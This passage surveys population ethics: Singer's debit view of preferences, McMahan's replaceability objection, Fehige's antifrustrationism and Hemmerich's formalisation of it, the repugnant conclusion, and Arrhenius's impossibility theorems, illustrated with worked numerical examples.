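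In a review of Singer's book, H. L. A. Hart asked why creating a new person could not make up for killing an existing one. Suppose the victim wants to live with strength 50, and her replacement will want to live with strength 60 and get what he wants. If satisfied preferences add to the total, the replacement more than makes up for the killing. Singer answered with what he called the debit view, on which creating a preference is like entering a debt in a ledger, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. On this view, satisfying the replacement's preference adds nothing to the total, while the victim's frustrated preference still counts against killing her.

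McMahan agrees that some desires are like thirst, in that we want water only on condition that we are going to stay alive. But people also have what Bernard Williams called categorical desires, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up, which give them a reason to stay alive. We are born without these desires and acquire them later. If acquiring and satisfying one only returned us to where we started, satisfying preferences could never make anyone's life good. McMahan adds that striving for things we don't yet have is often part of a good life.

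Singer saw that the debit view seemed to make it wrong to have children, because every child will have some unmet wants. He therefore also counted happiness as good in itself, whether or not anyone wants it. McMahan thinks this defeats the argument, because creating new people could then make up for killing someone. Suppose a new person would have frustrated wants of 20 and happiness of 100, and happiness counts a quarter as much as preferences. Creating that person adds 25 − 20 = 5. If killing someone frustrates a want of 50 and destroys happiness that counts for 25, the loss is 75, and sixteen new people would add 80. Singer could prevent this by holding that no amount of happiness can outweigh a frustrated preference, but then the happiness in a child's life couldn't justify creating the child.

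McMahan concludes that the account of welfare makes no difference to whether persons are replaceable. Hedonists and preference utilitarians both make persons replaceable if they take the total view, and avoid this if they take the prior existence view. But on the prior existence view, if someone will exist only because of our choice, what happens to them gives us no reason to choose differently, even if their life will be nothing but misery. McMahan rejects utilitarianism and relies on moral constraints against killing. Singer grants that McMahan "ably indicates the difficulties" of combining the two kinds of value.

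Chappell suggests that utilitarians could count death as bad in itself when it cuts short a person's plans and projects. A preference utilitarian can easily accept this, whereas a hedonist would have to admit that something besides pleasure matters. Counting death this way would rule out killing someone to replace them with a slightly happier person. But if we add up welfare across people, enough replacements will still outweigh the loss.

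### Whether a new satisfied want adds anything

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends a doctrine he calls antifrustrationism, which is close to Singer's debit view but does not add happiness as a separate good. It holds that, other things being equal, having a want and satisfying it is exactly as good as never having had it, while having a want and not satisfying it is worse. In one of his examples, which Dietz quotes, we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. Fehige doubts that we have done her a favour.

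Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, writes the view as a formula. Leaving out aversions, and treating each want as either met or unmet, it is

W = −(total strength of the person's unmet wants).

Suppose a couple could have a child who would get everything she ever wants except one thing. Her satisfied wants would have a total strength of 1,000, and the unmet one a strength of 1. If we subtract unmet wants from satisfied ones, her life scores 999. On Fehige's view only the unmet want counts, so her life scores −1, while having no child scores 0. His view therefore implies that it would be better if she were never born, however much she would enjoy her life and however glad she would be to have it.

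Fehige accepts the general result, in a line Arrhenius (2000) quotes in *Future Generations*: "Nothing can be better than an empty world". Arrhenius objects that a one-year life with every preference satisfied would then be better than a hundred-year life with one preference unsatisfied. Fehige also infers that it is wrong, other things being equal, to create someone who will have an unsatisfied preference. As Arrhenius points out, this inference needs a further principle about how we should act. A couple might be free to have the child even if the world would be slightly better without her.

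Singer once considered counting a life as worth living if its frustration stayed below a baseline. With a baseline of 10, the happy child scores 9. Hemmerich finds this arbitrary, and the baseline doesn't help with another of his cases, in which Anna is so depressed that her only remaining desire is to stay in bed, which she does.

| | Satisfied minus unmet | Fehige | With a baseline of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
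| Happy child with one unmet wish | 999 | −1 | 9 |
| Anna, whose one wish has strength 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Fehige's view and the baseline version both rank Anna above the child. They also change the verdict on the girl whose family kept her out of school. If we count satisfied wants, she would have been better off going to school than losing interest in it. On Fehige's view the two are equally good, since neither leaves her with an unmet wish. Fehige's view still gives a reason to use Zinke's adjustment machine to delete wants that people can't satisfy, but no reason to use it to add new ones.

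Dietz finds it hard to consistently accept Barry's point about existing wants without going as far as Fehige. Suppose a hypnotist is about to make someone want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, and we can't prevent it. It seems we would benefit her by ordering the book, even though she doesn't want it yet. But if satisfying the new want benefits her, it is hard to deny that creating and satisfying it does too. It also seems good to introduce a friend to a dish he will come to love, and bad for a newborn baby to die, although the baby has hardly any wants about the future.

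Counting every new satisfied want makes it too easy to benefit people. Hemmerich's examples include wanting 1 + 1 to equal 2, and wanting to live past the age of five when one already has. Merely forming such a want would make a person better off. Heathwood might reply that few people are genuinely attracted to arithmetic being true, but Hemmerich reports really wanting a beautiful equation to be true, and still wanting it after learning the proof.

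A hedonist can copy Fehige by counting only pain, so that a wonderful life with one headache would be worse than no life. But ignoring pleasure is harder to justify than ignoring satisfied preferences. We naturally think of a want as a lack, which satisfying it merely removes, but the smell of a garden can please someone who wasn't missing it.

### The repugnant conclusion

Hedonists who count new pleasure as a gain face the opposite problem. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 100, for a total of 1,000 billion. If 2,000 billion people each had a welfare of 1, which makes a life barely worth living, the total would be twice as large. For any population of very happy people, the total view implies that some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

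Preference utilitarians reach the same conclusion if they subtract frustrated wants from satisfied ones and add up the results. Their version can be stranger, because the people in the hedonist's huge population at least enjoy themselves slightly, whereas those in the preference utilitarian's might feel almost nothing and each have a single satisfied wish, that the sun should have risen this morning. Preference utilitarians also have a harder time saying which lives are worth living. Someone with more frustrated wants than satisfied ones may still be very glad to be alive, and a preference utilitarian has to decide whether to judge that life by the balance of wants or by the person's attitude towards it.

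Fehige avoids the conclusion because, on his view, no number of satisfied wants can outweigh an unmet one. But adding up unmet wants across people can rank a population with wonderful lives below one in torment. Suppose a hundred people each live in torment, with unmet wants of strength 500, for a total of −50,000. If 60,000 people have wonderful lives with one unmet wish of strength 1 each, their total is −60,000, which is worse. Fehige's own principle avoids this result because it matches the members of two populations one to one instead of adding up their frustration. Arrhenius objects that the principle then can't rank a large tormented population against a blissful one with one extra member.

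One could instead maximise average welfare. Arrhenius gives the example of one person with a welfare of 11. Adding nine people with a welfare of 1 lowers the average to 2, while adding one person with a welfare of −3 lowers it only to 4. On this view, it would therefore be better to create the miserable person than the nine whose lives are worth living. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed subtracting some positive level from the welfare of each new life, so that only a life above that level counts as a gain. If the level is 5, adding ten people at 1 makes things worse by 40, while adding one person at −30 makes them worse by 35, so it is again better to add the miserable person.

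Arrhenius shows that plausible judgements about populations conflict even when no theory is assumed. A small population in which everyone is very happy seems better than a huge one in which lives are poor but worth living. Adding people with poor but worthwhile lives to the small population doesn't seem to make it worse. But the enlarged population may be no better than the huge one, if the huge one has the same number of people, more total welfare and no inequality. The small population then can't be better than the huge one, which contradicts the first judgement. Arrhenius proves several theorems of this kind, each with a short list of modest conditions that no way of ranking populations can jointly meet.

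These theorems hold whether welfare is pleasure or preference satisfaction. Arrhenius (2011) notes in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* that earlier results of this kind all include a condition ruling out the repugnant conclusion, and that some philosophers think we should accept that conclusion. A hedonist who accepts it can keep the plain sum of welfare, but a preference utilitarian who does the same must also accept that enough barely conscious people who want the sun to have risen would be better than ten billion people with everything they could reasonably hope for.
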